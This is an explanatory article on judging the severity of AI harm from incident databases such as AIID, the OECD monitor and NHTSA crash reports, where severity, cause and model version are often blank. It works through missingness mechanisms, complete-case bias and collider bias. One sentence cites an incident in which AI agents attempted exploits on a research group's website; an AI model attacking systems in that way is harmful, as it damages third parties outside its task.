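# Drawing Conclusions About the Severity of AI Harm From Incident Data With Missing Fields

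## AI incident records and the fields they often lack

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or the environment. Several organisations keep public databases of these incidents, which regulators, researchers and journalists use to judge how serious the harm from AI is, which systems cause it and whether it is growing. Many of the records are incomplete. A typical entry has a date, a company and a short description, but often omits how severe the harm was, whether the AI system caused it, or which version of the system was running. Counting or averaging only the complete entries can give a figure that is too high or too low, depending on why fields are missing from the others.

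### Who keeps the records, and from what evidence

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit an incident, and editors review submissions before publishing them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors work from press reports, legal allegations and other disclosures, so they see only what is already public. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, does much of the work. The database credits him with 902 new incidents and the next name on the list, "Anonymous", with 156. Serial numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, which is only a rough guide to its size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new numbers between May and July and warned against reading the clusters among them as rates of harm.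 For example, a run of incidents from Kosovo came from Atherton's decision to work backward through local coverage there.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to produce most of its records. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry groups articles into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm happened), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. When an event enters the monitor, another language model fills in the remaining fields, including severity, from three articles. The monitor collects further articles for only four days, so a severity entry reflects the earliest coverage. The OECD site showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards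 in September 2026.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes public submissions and reviews them, but it has a broader scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024. They object to some entries, such as one on smog from a data centre's gas turbines, because no AI application produced the smog.

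MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID). Arcola AI, a company, uses a language model to rate the severity of each category of harm in AIID's reports, and a rating of 4 or higher counts as severe or catastrophic. MIT reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, and it describes the resulting patterns as indicative. Because the ratings are based on the same press reports, they cannot fill in facts that those reports omit.

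Companies fill in the crash records collected by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued in 2021 and amended for the third time in June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious enough. For Level 2, the crash must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user, while for automated driving, certain property damage is enough. Companies must report a crash even if their only evidence is an unverified customer complaint, though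 some have detailed telemetry from the car. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 unique crashes with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025, excluding Level 2. NHTSA has since sought approval to continue the collection for three more years.

The news-based totals overlap, and they fall when entries are checked. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD entries for actual harm, merged duplicates across AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The records gave a start date for the harm in only 4,276 cases. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, the records listed no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system.

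### One record, field by field

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, hit a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The table covers *Incident 1552* (2026), the AI Incident Database's record of the crash.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | 1552 | Known |
| Date | 2026-06-19 | Known |
| Description: the event | Car struck a home and killed a resident | Known |
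| Description: the system's role | Driver assistance was on; the driver overrode it with the accelerator | Alleged, the first by the driver and the second by a Tesla executive |
| Developer | Tesla; "Automated driving system developers" | Tesla known, the general class inferred |
| Deployer | The driver; "Drivers" | Inferred |
| Harmed parties | The resident; "Home occupants"; "Building occupants" | Resident known, the general classes inferred |
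| Implicated system | "Tesla Autopilot"; "Automated driving systems" | Alleged |
| Reports | One *New York Times* article | Known |
| Severity | No such field | Blank |
| Cause | No such field | Blank |
| Software version | No such field | Blank |

AIID puts "alleged" before every developer, deployer, harmed party and system it lists, however strong the evidence is. Who counts as the deployer depends on the definition used. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, which does not count a person using a system privately as a deployer, so they would not list a private driver as one.

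The description mentions a death, so a person reading it can easily tell how severe the incident was, but a program that tallies fields will miss this. The cause is much harder to determine. The driver told the sheriff's office that he was using the technology, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that its role, if any, was unclear. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's vice president of AI and software posted that the car was going 73 miles per hour and that the driver had overridden the system. It adds that the driver was not intoxicated. The driver's and Tesla's accounts can both be true, since a driver can switch the system on and then override it with the pedal.

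The OECD monitor has an entry for the same crash, *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026), dated the day after it happened. The entry's AI-generated text describes the death as "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot" and classes it as direct harm from the use of an AI system. An analyst who merges the two databases will find a blank field in one and a definite cause in the other, with no new evidence to support it.

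### What the databases have in common

*Severity* is how bad the harm was, such as whether someone was bruised or killed, how much money was lost, or how many people were affected. It is separate from the type of harm, since a bruise and a death are both "physical". *Causal attribution* states whether and how the AI system's behaviour caused the harm. Paeth and colleagues frame this as a counterfactual test, in which the behaviour caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. *Model version* is the release in use at the time of the incident, such as the software build in a car or the dated model behind a chatbot.

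Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the columns of AIID and AIAAIC and found only six that matched: incident ID, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only AIID had a field for the harmed parties, while AIAAIC had several fields that AIID lacked, including country, sector, system name, technology and purpose. The number of matching fields may be only five, because their paper on a standard schema treats the incident summary as absent from AIAAIC.

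The schema paper proposes 26 public fields and checks whether AIAAIC and AIID have each one. Six, including severity, cause and application version, were in neither database. AIAAIC has columns for harm, but only premium members can see them. AIID has since added a field for the implicated system, but in the Katy record it contains a product name with no version.

Outside researchers have filled some of the gap by annotating AIID's incidents. When the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 annotated using a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 188 annotated using Goals, Methods, and Failures, a second taxonomy that deals with technical causes. Each taxonomy therefore covered less than a third of the incidents. Annotators using the second taxonomy mark each entry as "known" or "potential" so that later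 users can tell facts from guesses, a distinction missing from the main record.

### Missing fields and missing reports

A *missing field* is an entry in an existing record that is blank, marked "unknown", withheld or filled with a default value. In May 2024, "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer in AIID, with 23 incidents in Agarwal and Nene's tally, behind Tesla, Facebook and Google. Default values are harder to spot. In Atherton's list of new records, a Facebook deepfake scam is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. The same list has no date for the Katy crash, although the incident's own page does.

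A *missing report* is an incident that never entered the database. NHTSA acknowledges that the crash order produces both missing reports and reports with missing fields. A manufacturer whose Level 2 cars send back little data may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, so the crash may go unreported. A manufacturer with good telemetry may learn of an air bag deployment almost at once and file promptly without knowing whether anyone was hurt, so its report lacks the injury severity. If the manufacturer later learns more, it must update the report, including the highest alleged severity, but it has no duty to find out. Better telemetry can also make a manufacturer appear to have more crashes than a rival that only hears about fewer.

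Missing fields and missing reports need different treatment. An analyst can count missing fields and get some clue to their contents from the rest of each record. Any estimate of missing reports has to come from outside the database, which contains no trace of them.

### Withheld, not yet known, and lost

Some facts missing from incident records are on file elsewhere. Paeth and colleagues call information *unavailable* when the person compiling the record cannot get it, and *unattainable* when nobody can. Much about the Katy crash is unavailable in this sense. The Free Press Journal reported that the authorities planned to retrieve the car's event data recorder and onboard logs to establish whether the system was on and what the driver did. Companies reporting to NHTSA may also ask it to withhold three fields from the public: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within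 the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative.

Caution can leave a field blank, just as secrecy can. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database concerns AI agents, run by a testing firm, that attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's report, which the database reproduces in part, omits the models' names because Epoch AI had not independently verified them. Other fields are blank only because the information is not yet available. After an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the city gave the cause as unknown and under investigation.

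Some missing information is unattainable, which leaves the analyst with estimates, whereas a follow-up call or a legal demand can fill a field that is only unavailable. The relevant inputs and outputs may never have been logged, or someone may have destroyed the logs. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its input text and its operator's customisations, so even the developer may be unable to reconstruct what was running. Causation is inherently unattainable in part, because no log can show what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting will leave gaps.

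### Three quantities people want from the data

The most modest quantity is the share of recorded incidents that are severe. With $n$ records, and $s_i$ equal to 1 if incident $i$ was severe and 0 if it was not, the share is

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Calculating the share of recorded incidents that are severe requires a severity field in every record and a fixed threshold for "severe". Claiming that AI caused the severe harm also requires causal attribution. The share describes only the database, and it can change if an editor spends a month adding incidents from one place, such as Kosovo.

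Total harm asks for much more:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i h_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of incidents in some period, including unreported ones, $h_i$ is the amount of harm in a unit that can be added, such as deaths or dollars, and $a_i$ is the fraction of that harm due to the AI system. Calculating the sum requires severity as an amount, not a label such as "high", along with causal attribution, dates, and an estimate of the missing reports. It also requires enough identifying detail to avoid counting a crash three times if it appears in three databases.

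The third quantity is harm per unit of use, which people need to compare a system's safety with that of another system or its own predecessor. For version $v$ it is $H_v / E_v$, where $E_v$ is the *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as conversations, users or miles driven. Incident records have to include the model version so that each harm is counted under the right $v$, but exposure has to come from other sources. NHTSA does not require companies to submit how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it publishes crash counts without adjusting for either, so a company with more crashes may just have driven more miles.

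Analysts can include the Katy crash in the first calculation now, because the death is clear from the description. They can't include it in the second until they have a value for $a_i$, which they may or may not be able to get from the car's logs. For the third, they would also need the software version in that car and the number of miles other cars had driven with that version switched on.

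## Why a field is blank and how the reason biases the result

The share of recorded incidents that are severe is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. The obvious method is to drop every record with a blank severity field and calculate the share among the rest, which statisticians call *complete-case analysis*. Whether the result is accurate depends on the *missingness mechanism*, the process that determines which fields people leave blank.

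### Three missingness mechanisms

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians have since sorted these processes into three kinds on that basis. Let $S$ equal 1 if an incident was severe and 0 if it was not. Let $X$ stand for the fields that every record contains, such as the company and the date, and let $R$ equal 1 if the record gives the severity and 0 if that field is blank.

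Severity is *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the incident:

$$P(R=1 \mid S, X) = P(R=1).$$

This would hold if a software fault erased the severity entry from one record in ten, whatever the record was about.

Severity is *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance of a blank depends only on things the record does contain:

$$P(R=1 \mid S, X) = P(R=1 \mid X).$$

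Suppose one carmaker's staff look up the injuries for most of their crash reports and another's look them up for only a few, but neither group decides which to look up based on how bad the injuries were. The second carmaker's reports then have more blanks, but within each carmaker's reports the blanks are unrelated to severity. Such data are called "missing at random". Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, note that several authors consider the name a misnomer, since the blanks are random only after accounting for the recorded fields, such as the carmaker.

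Severity is *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance of a blank depends on the severity itself, even after allowing for everything recorded:

$$P(R=1 \mid S=1, X) \neq P(R=1 \mid S=0, X).$$

Missing not at random (MNAR) is also called *informative missingness*, because a blank is itself evidence about the missing value. For example, if a carmaker's lawyers keep injury details out of reports on serious crashes, a blank suggests a serious crash. A blank suggests a minor crash if police establish the injuries in fatal crashes but nobody follows up minor ones.

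Of the three mechanisms, missing not at random (MNAR) is the most likely for severity. A carmaker that reports a crash to NHTSA before it knows how badly anyone was hurt is more likely to hear later about a death than about a bruise, so the severity fields that stay blank will tend to belong to milder crashes.

MAR matters because standard methods depend on it. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, explain that under MAR an analyst using likelihood or Bayesian methods need not model the missingness mechanism. This holds only if the analysis uses all the recorded data and the parameters that govern the harm are separate from those that govern the blanks. Complete-case analysis fails the first requirement because it discards the data in incomplete records.

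### How far off complete-case analysis can be

Let $p$ be the true share of severe incidents among $n$ records. Suppose that whoever compiles the records fills in the severity for a fraction $r_1$ of the severe incidents and a fraction $r_0$ of the others. The complete records then include $npr_1$ severe incidents and $n(1-p)r_0$ others, so complete-case analysis gives

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}.$$

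The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of severe incidents for each one that was not severe. Dividing the severe complete records by the others gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}}}{1-p_{\text{obs}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by $r_1/r_0$. The table applies this to 1,000 records of which 100 are severe, a true share of 10%.

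| $r_1$ | $r_0$ | Severe, filled in | Not severe, filled in | Blank | Observed share severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 | 180 | 740 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 720 | 260 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 80 | 360 | 560 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 10% |

If 10% of incidents are severe, but people fill in the severity field four times as often for severe incidents as for others, the share of severe incidents among completed records will be about three times too high. If they fill it in four times as often for the other incidents, the share will be 2.7%, nearly four times too low. The proportion of blanks is a poor guide to the size of this error. A database with 26% of its severity fields blank can produce the 2.7% figure, while one with 90% blank gives the right answer if severe and minor incidents are equally likely to have a blank field. Collecting more records reduces the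 random error but not this bias, because it doesn't change $r_1/r_0$, the ratio of the completion rate for severe incidents to the rate for others.

By the same formula, a change in record-keeping can create a false trend. Suppose that in one year the compilers fill in the severity of 80% of severe incidents and 20% of the others, and that the next year they put more effort into the others and fill in 40% of them. The ratio $r_1/r_0$ falls from 4 to 2, and the observed share of severe incidents falls from 31% to 18%, although the true share was 10% in both years. A plot of the observed share would wrongly suggest that AI incidents were becoming less severe. If a staff shortage instead left the compilers time for only the worst cases, incidents would appear to be becoming more severe.

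Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that trends are more trustworthy than absolute figures if the measurement protocol stays fixed, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. For severity shares, this requires $r_1/r_0$ to stay the same, and a new form, editor or reporting rule could change it.

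### Comparing two developers

A comparison between two developers can survive blanks that ruin both of their individual figures. Write $r_1^A$ and $r_0^A$ for developer A's fill-in rates and do the same for B. Dividing B's observed odds by A's gives

$$\text{observed odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{r_1^B/r_0^B}{r_1^A/r_0^A}.$$

The last factor equals 1 whenever $r_1/r_0$ is the same for both developers. Suppose 10% of A's incidents and 20% of B's are severe, so B's odds of severity are 2.25 times A's. If $r_1/r_0$ is 4 for both, the observed shares are 31% and 50%. Both are far too high, but B's observed odds are still 2.25 times A's. The difference between the shares, however, grows from 10 percentage points to 19.

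If $r_1/r_0$ is 4 for A but 1 for B, A's observed share is 31% and B's is 20%, so A looks more dangerous than B even though it is the safer developer.

Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, set out the general conditions. (The "exposure" in their title is the suspected cause of a disease, which here corresponds to the developer and not to the amount of use.) The odds ratio is unbiased in large samples if the chance of a complete record depends only on the developer, or only on severity. It is also unbiased if the chance depends on both, provided it is a product of two separate factors:

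$$P(R=1 \mid \text{developer}, S) = s(\text{developer}) \times t(S).$$

One developer's records can therefore be half as complete as another's, as long as they are half as complete for both severe and minor incidents. For example, one developer might fill in the severity field for 80% of severe incidents and 20% of minor ones, and the other for 40% and 10%. The field is then MNAR, and the overall share of severe incidents is still wrong. Epidemiologists rely on the same property in case-control studies, where they recruit people according to whether they have the disease.

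The ratio $r_1/r_0$ may well differ between AI companies. A carmaker with good telemetry may file many reports with the injuries unknown and later fill them in mainly for crashes that lead to complaints or lawsuits, which would put its ratio well above 1. A carmaker that hears about crashes from its customers will often learn of the crash and the injury together, so its ratio may be close to 1. Comparing only their complete reports would make the carmaker with telemetry look worse than it is.

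The cancellation can also fail when "severe" is a cut-off on a finer scale, as it is in MIT's tracker. If a compiler is more likely to record ten deaths than one, $r_1$ will be higher for the developer whose severe incidents tend to be worse, even if the compiler treats both developers alike. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines this problem for a true odds ratio of 1.5. The bias is very small when recording depends only weakly on the underlying scale, even with many blanks, but it grows as that dependence gets stronger and blanks become more common.

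Bartlett and colleagues recommend checking whether missingness in a field is related to other variables. In records of 16,327 British flight crew, they found that whether body mass index was missing was related to age, sex, route and flying hours. After adjusting for these, it was not related to whether the person later died, which made it plausible to compare death rates using only the complete records. The check works less well when severity is the blank field, because nobody can see whether the blank records are the severe ones. Bartlett and colleagues also warn that associations can cancel each other out, so that a pattern of missingness that biases the result looks harmless.

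### Graphs of what causes the blanks

Mohan and Pearl represent the mechanism as a *missingness graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects in which each incomplete field has an extra node for whether it is blank. Their example is a school survey of age, gender and obesity. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident (MCAR), no arrow points to the obesity field's extra node. If rebellious teenagers refuse to give their weight (MAR), an arrow runs to that node from age, which the school already has on file. If obese pupils are too embarrassed to answer (MNAR), the arrow runs from obesity itself.

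The graph helps the analyst decide whether a quantity is *recoverable*, meaning that some procedure would get it right given enough incomplete records. Suppose a database holds 500 incidents from each of two developers, A and B. Of A's incidents, 5% are severe, and compilers record the severity of 80%. Of B's, 15% are severe, and compilers record the severity of 20%. Only the developer affects whether severity is recorded, so severity is MAR. The complete records contain 20 severe incidents out of 400 for A and 15 out of 100 for B. Pooling them gives 35 out of 500, or 7%, while the true share is 10%.

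Here the analyst can recover the true overall share. Within each developer, the complete records are a random sample, so they give the right shares, 5% and 15%. The incomplete records still name the developer, so the analyst can see that each developer accounts for half of all incidents. The overall share is therefore the average of 5% and 15%, which is 10%. This method works because the graph has no arrow from severity to the node that marks whether severity is blank.

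If there is such an arrow, the share is generally not recoverable, and Mohan and Pearl prove that no algorithm can get round this however large the sample. There is an exception. Suppose every crash record gives the type of road, and that road type affects whether the severity is blank only by affecting how severe the crash is. Among complete records, 60% of severe crashes and 10% of the others happened on fast roads. Among all records, 15% did. The true share $p$ then has to satisfy

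$$0.6\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.15,$$

which gives $p$ = 10%, even though severity causes its own blanks. The trick needs a field that everyone fills in, that differs clearly between severe and minor incidents, and that has no separate influence on the blanks. The last requirement is hard to meet. If police write a report on every crash on a fast road and on few others, road type affects the blanks directly and the calculation is wrong.

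### Why the records cannot reveal the mechanism

All of these recoveries start from an assumption about what causes the blanks, and the records usually cannot confirm it. Take the first row of the earlier table. The analyst sees 80 severe incidents, 180 others and 740 blanks, and could explain them in any of these ways:

| Assumption about the blanks | $r_1$ | $r_0$ | Severe incidents among the 740 blanks | Implied true share |
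|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers record severe incidents more often | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20 | 10% |
| Severity makes no difference | 0.26 | 0.26 | 228 | 31% |
| Compilers record severe incidents less often | 0.125 | 0.50 | 560 | 64% |

Each explanation predicts exactly 80, 180 and 740. No statistical test can choose between them, because they disagree only about values that nobody recorded.

Molenberghs and colleagues extend this point to models of any complexity. They take an MNAR model fitted to incomplete data and split it into two parts, one that describes the recorded values and the pattern of blanks, and one that predicts the missing values from the recorded ones. They then replace the second part with a prediction that is the same for every pattern of blanks, as MAR requires. The recorded data can't show whether the second part is right, so the new model fits them exactly as well as the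 old one but predicts different values for the blanks. Software that tests MAR against MNAR is therefore comparing it with one particular MNAR model, and the result depends on whether that model is right.

The counterpart that Molenberghs and colleagues construct always keeps the fit to the recorded data, but it is truly MAR only under an extra condition. The statistician Kano added this qualification in 2014, and *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) restates it in more general form. For data that take a limited number of values, such as severity grades, Gill, Robins and colleagues showed in a 1997 publication that some MAR counterpart always exists if the underlying distribution can change as well. It changes in the table too, where the explanation in which severity makes no difference needs a true share of 31% instead of 10%. The lesson for someone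 analysing incidents is the same, and Morikawa and colleagues agree that the data cannot in general verify MAR.

A stricter version of missing at random (MAR) can sometimes be refuted. Mohan and Pearl define MAR to mean that blanks depend only on fields that are complete in every record. (Rubin's definition also lets them depend on a field that is filled in for that record but blank in others.) The stricter version is testable whenever at least two fields have blanks. Suppose severity and software version are sometimes blank, while the developer is always known. Among one developer's records that give the severity, severe incidents should then be missing the version no more often than minor ones. If companies withhold the version more often after serious crashes, the test will show it and the analyst can drop the assumption. Passing the test proves little, because severity may still affect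 whether the severity field itself is blank.

Evidence about why fields are blank has to come from outside the records, for instance from asking the people who left them blank or investigating a sample of the blank fields. Without such evidence, the analyst can do a sensitivity analysis, reporting how the answer changes as $r_1/r_0$ varies.

### Missing reports and the six filters

The same algebra applies to incidents that never reached the database. If severe incidents enter it with probability $q_1$ and others with probability $q_0$, then

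$$\text{observed odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{q_1}{q_0} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

Here the true odds are the odds among all incidents, whether or not they are in the database. The number of blanks limits the possible values of $r_1$ and $r_0$, but nothing in the database limits those of $q_1$ and $q_0$.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. The filters work differently for two kinds of incident the paper mentions, such as a fatal collision with an autonomous vehicle and a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

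- **Detection.** Someone has to be able to notice the harm. A death on the road is obvious, whereas a rejected borrower sees one refusal and has no view of the pattern.
- **Attribution.** Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Crash investigators will ask what the vehicle was doing, but the borrower may not know that a model made the decision.
- **Recording.** Someone has to create a record, and the record has to survive. The collision leaves a police file. The lender may replace its model without anyone having written down what was wrong with it.
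- **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who reports it. Regulators and journalists take an interest in fatal crashes, while no single borrower may be able to afford a lawsuit.
- **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. Volunteers mostly submit articles they happen to read, and those articles are mostly in English.
- **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident, which differs from one database to another.

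The probabilities of passing each filter multiply, so a modest advantage at each one becomes a large advantage overall. If severe incidents are 1.5 times as likely as others to pass each of the six filters, $q_1/q_0$ is $1.5^6$, or about 11. A true severe share of 10% would then appear as 56%, before any blank fields distort it further.

The bias could also favour less severe incidents. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to individuals and under-represent slow harm spread across many people. The credit-scoring model might cause more total damage than the collision, and if severity means total damage, $q_1/q_0$ could be below 1.

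Databases can also record the same incident more than once. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the OECD monitor for US cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. So an incident that newspapers cover for months can be counted several times, even though most incidents are never counted.

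Companies rarely disclose AI incidents to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and searched the companies' filings for any mention of them. The companies had reported 33 (1.7%), 27 in filings about particular events and 6 in annual or quarterly reports. Because SEC filings are meant for investors, a company may have told a safety regulator or its customers about an incident without mentioning it there. The sample also leaves out unregistered companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. And since all 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, the 1.7% figure doesn't measure how many incidents only the companies know about.

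*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a separate study of the AI Incident Database, supports the same conclusion. It examined the reports that editors had tagged as responses to an incident. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from other people or quotations that journalists had obtained by asking.

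### A false link between severity and fame

Because companies are mostly silent, the press decides much of what enters the databases. Journalists may cover an incident because the harm was severe or because the company is famous, among other reasons. This makes press coverage what statisticians call a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases selected on a collider can create an association between those two variables that does not exist in the wider population. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. Among its students, the good athletes will tend to be weaker academically, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants.

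Suppose that famous and obscure AI developers each have 1,000 incidents, 10% of them severe. The table compares two patterns of press coverage. In the first, either severity or a famous developer is enough to attract attention. In the second, severity and fame each triple an incident's chance of entering the database.

| Incidents | True number | Enter if either is enough | Enter if the effects multiply |
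|---|---|---|---|
| Famous developer, severe | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Famous developer, not severe | 900 | 270 | 270 |
| Obscure developer, severe | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Obscure developer, not severe | 900 | 18 | 90 |
| **Share severe, famous** | **10%** | **25%** | **25%** |
| **Share severe, obscure** | **10%** | **77%** | **25%** |

If either severity or a well-known developer is enough to get an incident into the database, obscure developers' incidents appear three times as likely to be severe as those of well-known developers. Few of the obscure developers' minor incidents were recorded, because nobody had a reason to write about them. If the two effects on the chance of entry multiply instead, the share of severe incidents is too high for both groups but equal, and the false link disappears. This is the product condition of Bartlett and colleagues, applied to whether an incident enters the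 database instead of whether its record is complete.

Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, note that researchers readily accept that selection distorts how common something appears, but often assume it doesn't distort associations. The multiplying column shows when that assumption is safe. News coverage is probably closer to the other column, because a trivial chatbot error gets reported if the chatbot is Google's but rarely otherwise.

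Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies developed or deployed the system in 35% of the AI Incident Database's 962 incidents, and they caution that the database reflects what the media find surprising or controversial. Large companies also have the most users, so some of that 35% must come from wider use rather than media attention. An analyst who finds that small developers' incidents are more severe than Google's or Tesla's should first check how many minor incidents from small developers the database contains. If there are hardly any, the difference could exist only because such incidents tend to go unrecorded.

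## When the severity of harm is not recorded

Companies must report qualifying crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance to NHTSA whether or not the press covers them, but injury severity is missing from most of the reports.

### Injuries in the driver-assistance data

NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covered the 392 crashes that companies had reported by 15 May 2022. The companies had given the injury severity for only 98. Six of those were fatal and five caused serious injuries. CarExpert, a motoring site, lists another 22 with moderate injuries and 19 with minor ones, which leaves 46 with no reported injury.

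Severity was recorded for 98 of the 392 crashes, and 11 of those 98 were serious or fatal. Complete-case analysis, which uses only the crashes with a recorded severity, therefore gives 11%. Dividing by all 392 gives 2.8%, but that assumes nobody was seriously hurt or killed in the other 294. The true share could be far higher than either figure.

NHTSA's severity chart leaves out one fatal crash, even though its severity was known, because the company left a different field blank. NHTSA had sorted the crashes by whether companies answered "No" when asked if the vehicle had an automated driving system, and the company had not answered that question for this crash.

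Many of the unknown severities probably come from cars that automatically reported an air bag deployment but not whether anyone was hurt. Telematics, the data that cars send to their manufacturers, were a source for 258 of the 392 crashes, and complaints or claims for 139. NHTSA's summary doesn't break severity down by source, but we would expect about 294 unknowns if most telematics reports lacked injury information and companies, which have no duty to find out more, did not follow up.

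The data have since grown about elevenfold. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) merged NHTSA's releases, removed duplicates and found 3,763 crashes reported by Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. FSD, or "Full Self-Driving", is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance product. The table compares these figures with those from 2022, including the split by manufacturer that Land Line's *Incomplete data clouds impact of hundreds of autonomous vehicle crashes* gave.

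| | June 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crashes | 392 | About 4,400 |
| Reported by Tesla | 273 | 3,763 |
| Reported by Honda | 90 | No figure |
| Reported by all other companies | 29 | About 660, including Honda |
| Severity unknown | 294 | The "vast majority" of Tesla's |
| Deaths | 6 fatal crashes | 57 reported deaths |

The figure of 57 deaths is the least reliable in the table. It comes from a social media post by Electrek's editor, which the vendor BASENOR relayed in a blog post, *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*. Electrek doesn't give an exact count of unknown severities, so these sources aren't enough to calculate the 2026 equivalent of 11 out of 98.

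Severity is not among the three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold, so a severity of "Unknown" is what the company itself entered. Electrek is therefore only partly right to link the unknown severities to Tesla's secrecy. But Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. If a Honda report doesn't give the severity, an analyst can look for injuries in the narrative, which is almost never possible with a Tesla report. Filling in missing severities from narratives would improve the data for the other large manufacturers but not for Tesla, which has most of the crashes.

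### What researchers do with "Unknown"

Reports on automated driving systems are more complete. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used them in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* to train a model that predicts injury severity. They began with 2,295 rows, kept the latest version of each report and merged reports of the same crash, which left 1,520 incidents. They then removed records with invalid injury labels or missing variables, which left 1,477. Of these, 1,336 (90%) involved no injury, 109 a minor injury and 32 a moderate injury or worse.

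The 43 removed incidents are only 2.8% of the total, so removing them would be harmless for most purposes, but it could substantially change the count of rare, severe outcomes. The most severe category contains fewer than 43 incidents, and it would be almost a third larger if ten of the removed incidents belonged there.

Comparing the two kinds of automation also shows how misleading the completed fields can be. In the 2022 Level 2 data, 33 of the 98 crashes with known severity (34%) caused at least a moderate injury, against 2% in the sample that Li and colleagues used. Companies have to report much milder crashes for automated driving than for Level 2, so these figures do not show that crashes involving driver assistance are 15 times as likely to cause such an injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) told NHTSA that it had excluded 78% of otherwise eligible crashes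 from a study of driverless vehicles because they were milder than those human drivers typically report to police. Blank fields add to the difference, since three-quarters of the Level 2 crashes had no severity recorded.

Other researchers keep unknown values in their data. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) combined crash reports on both levels of automation. They dropped variables with more than half their values missing and wrote "Unknown" in the remaining blanks in categorical fields. They describe most of the crashes as harmless or involving minor injuries, but the data can support this only for crashes with a recorded severity.

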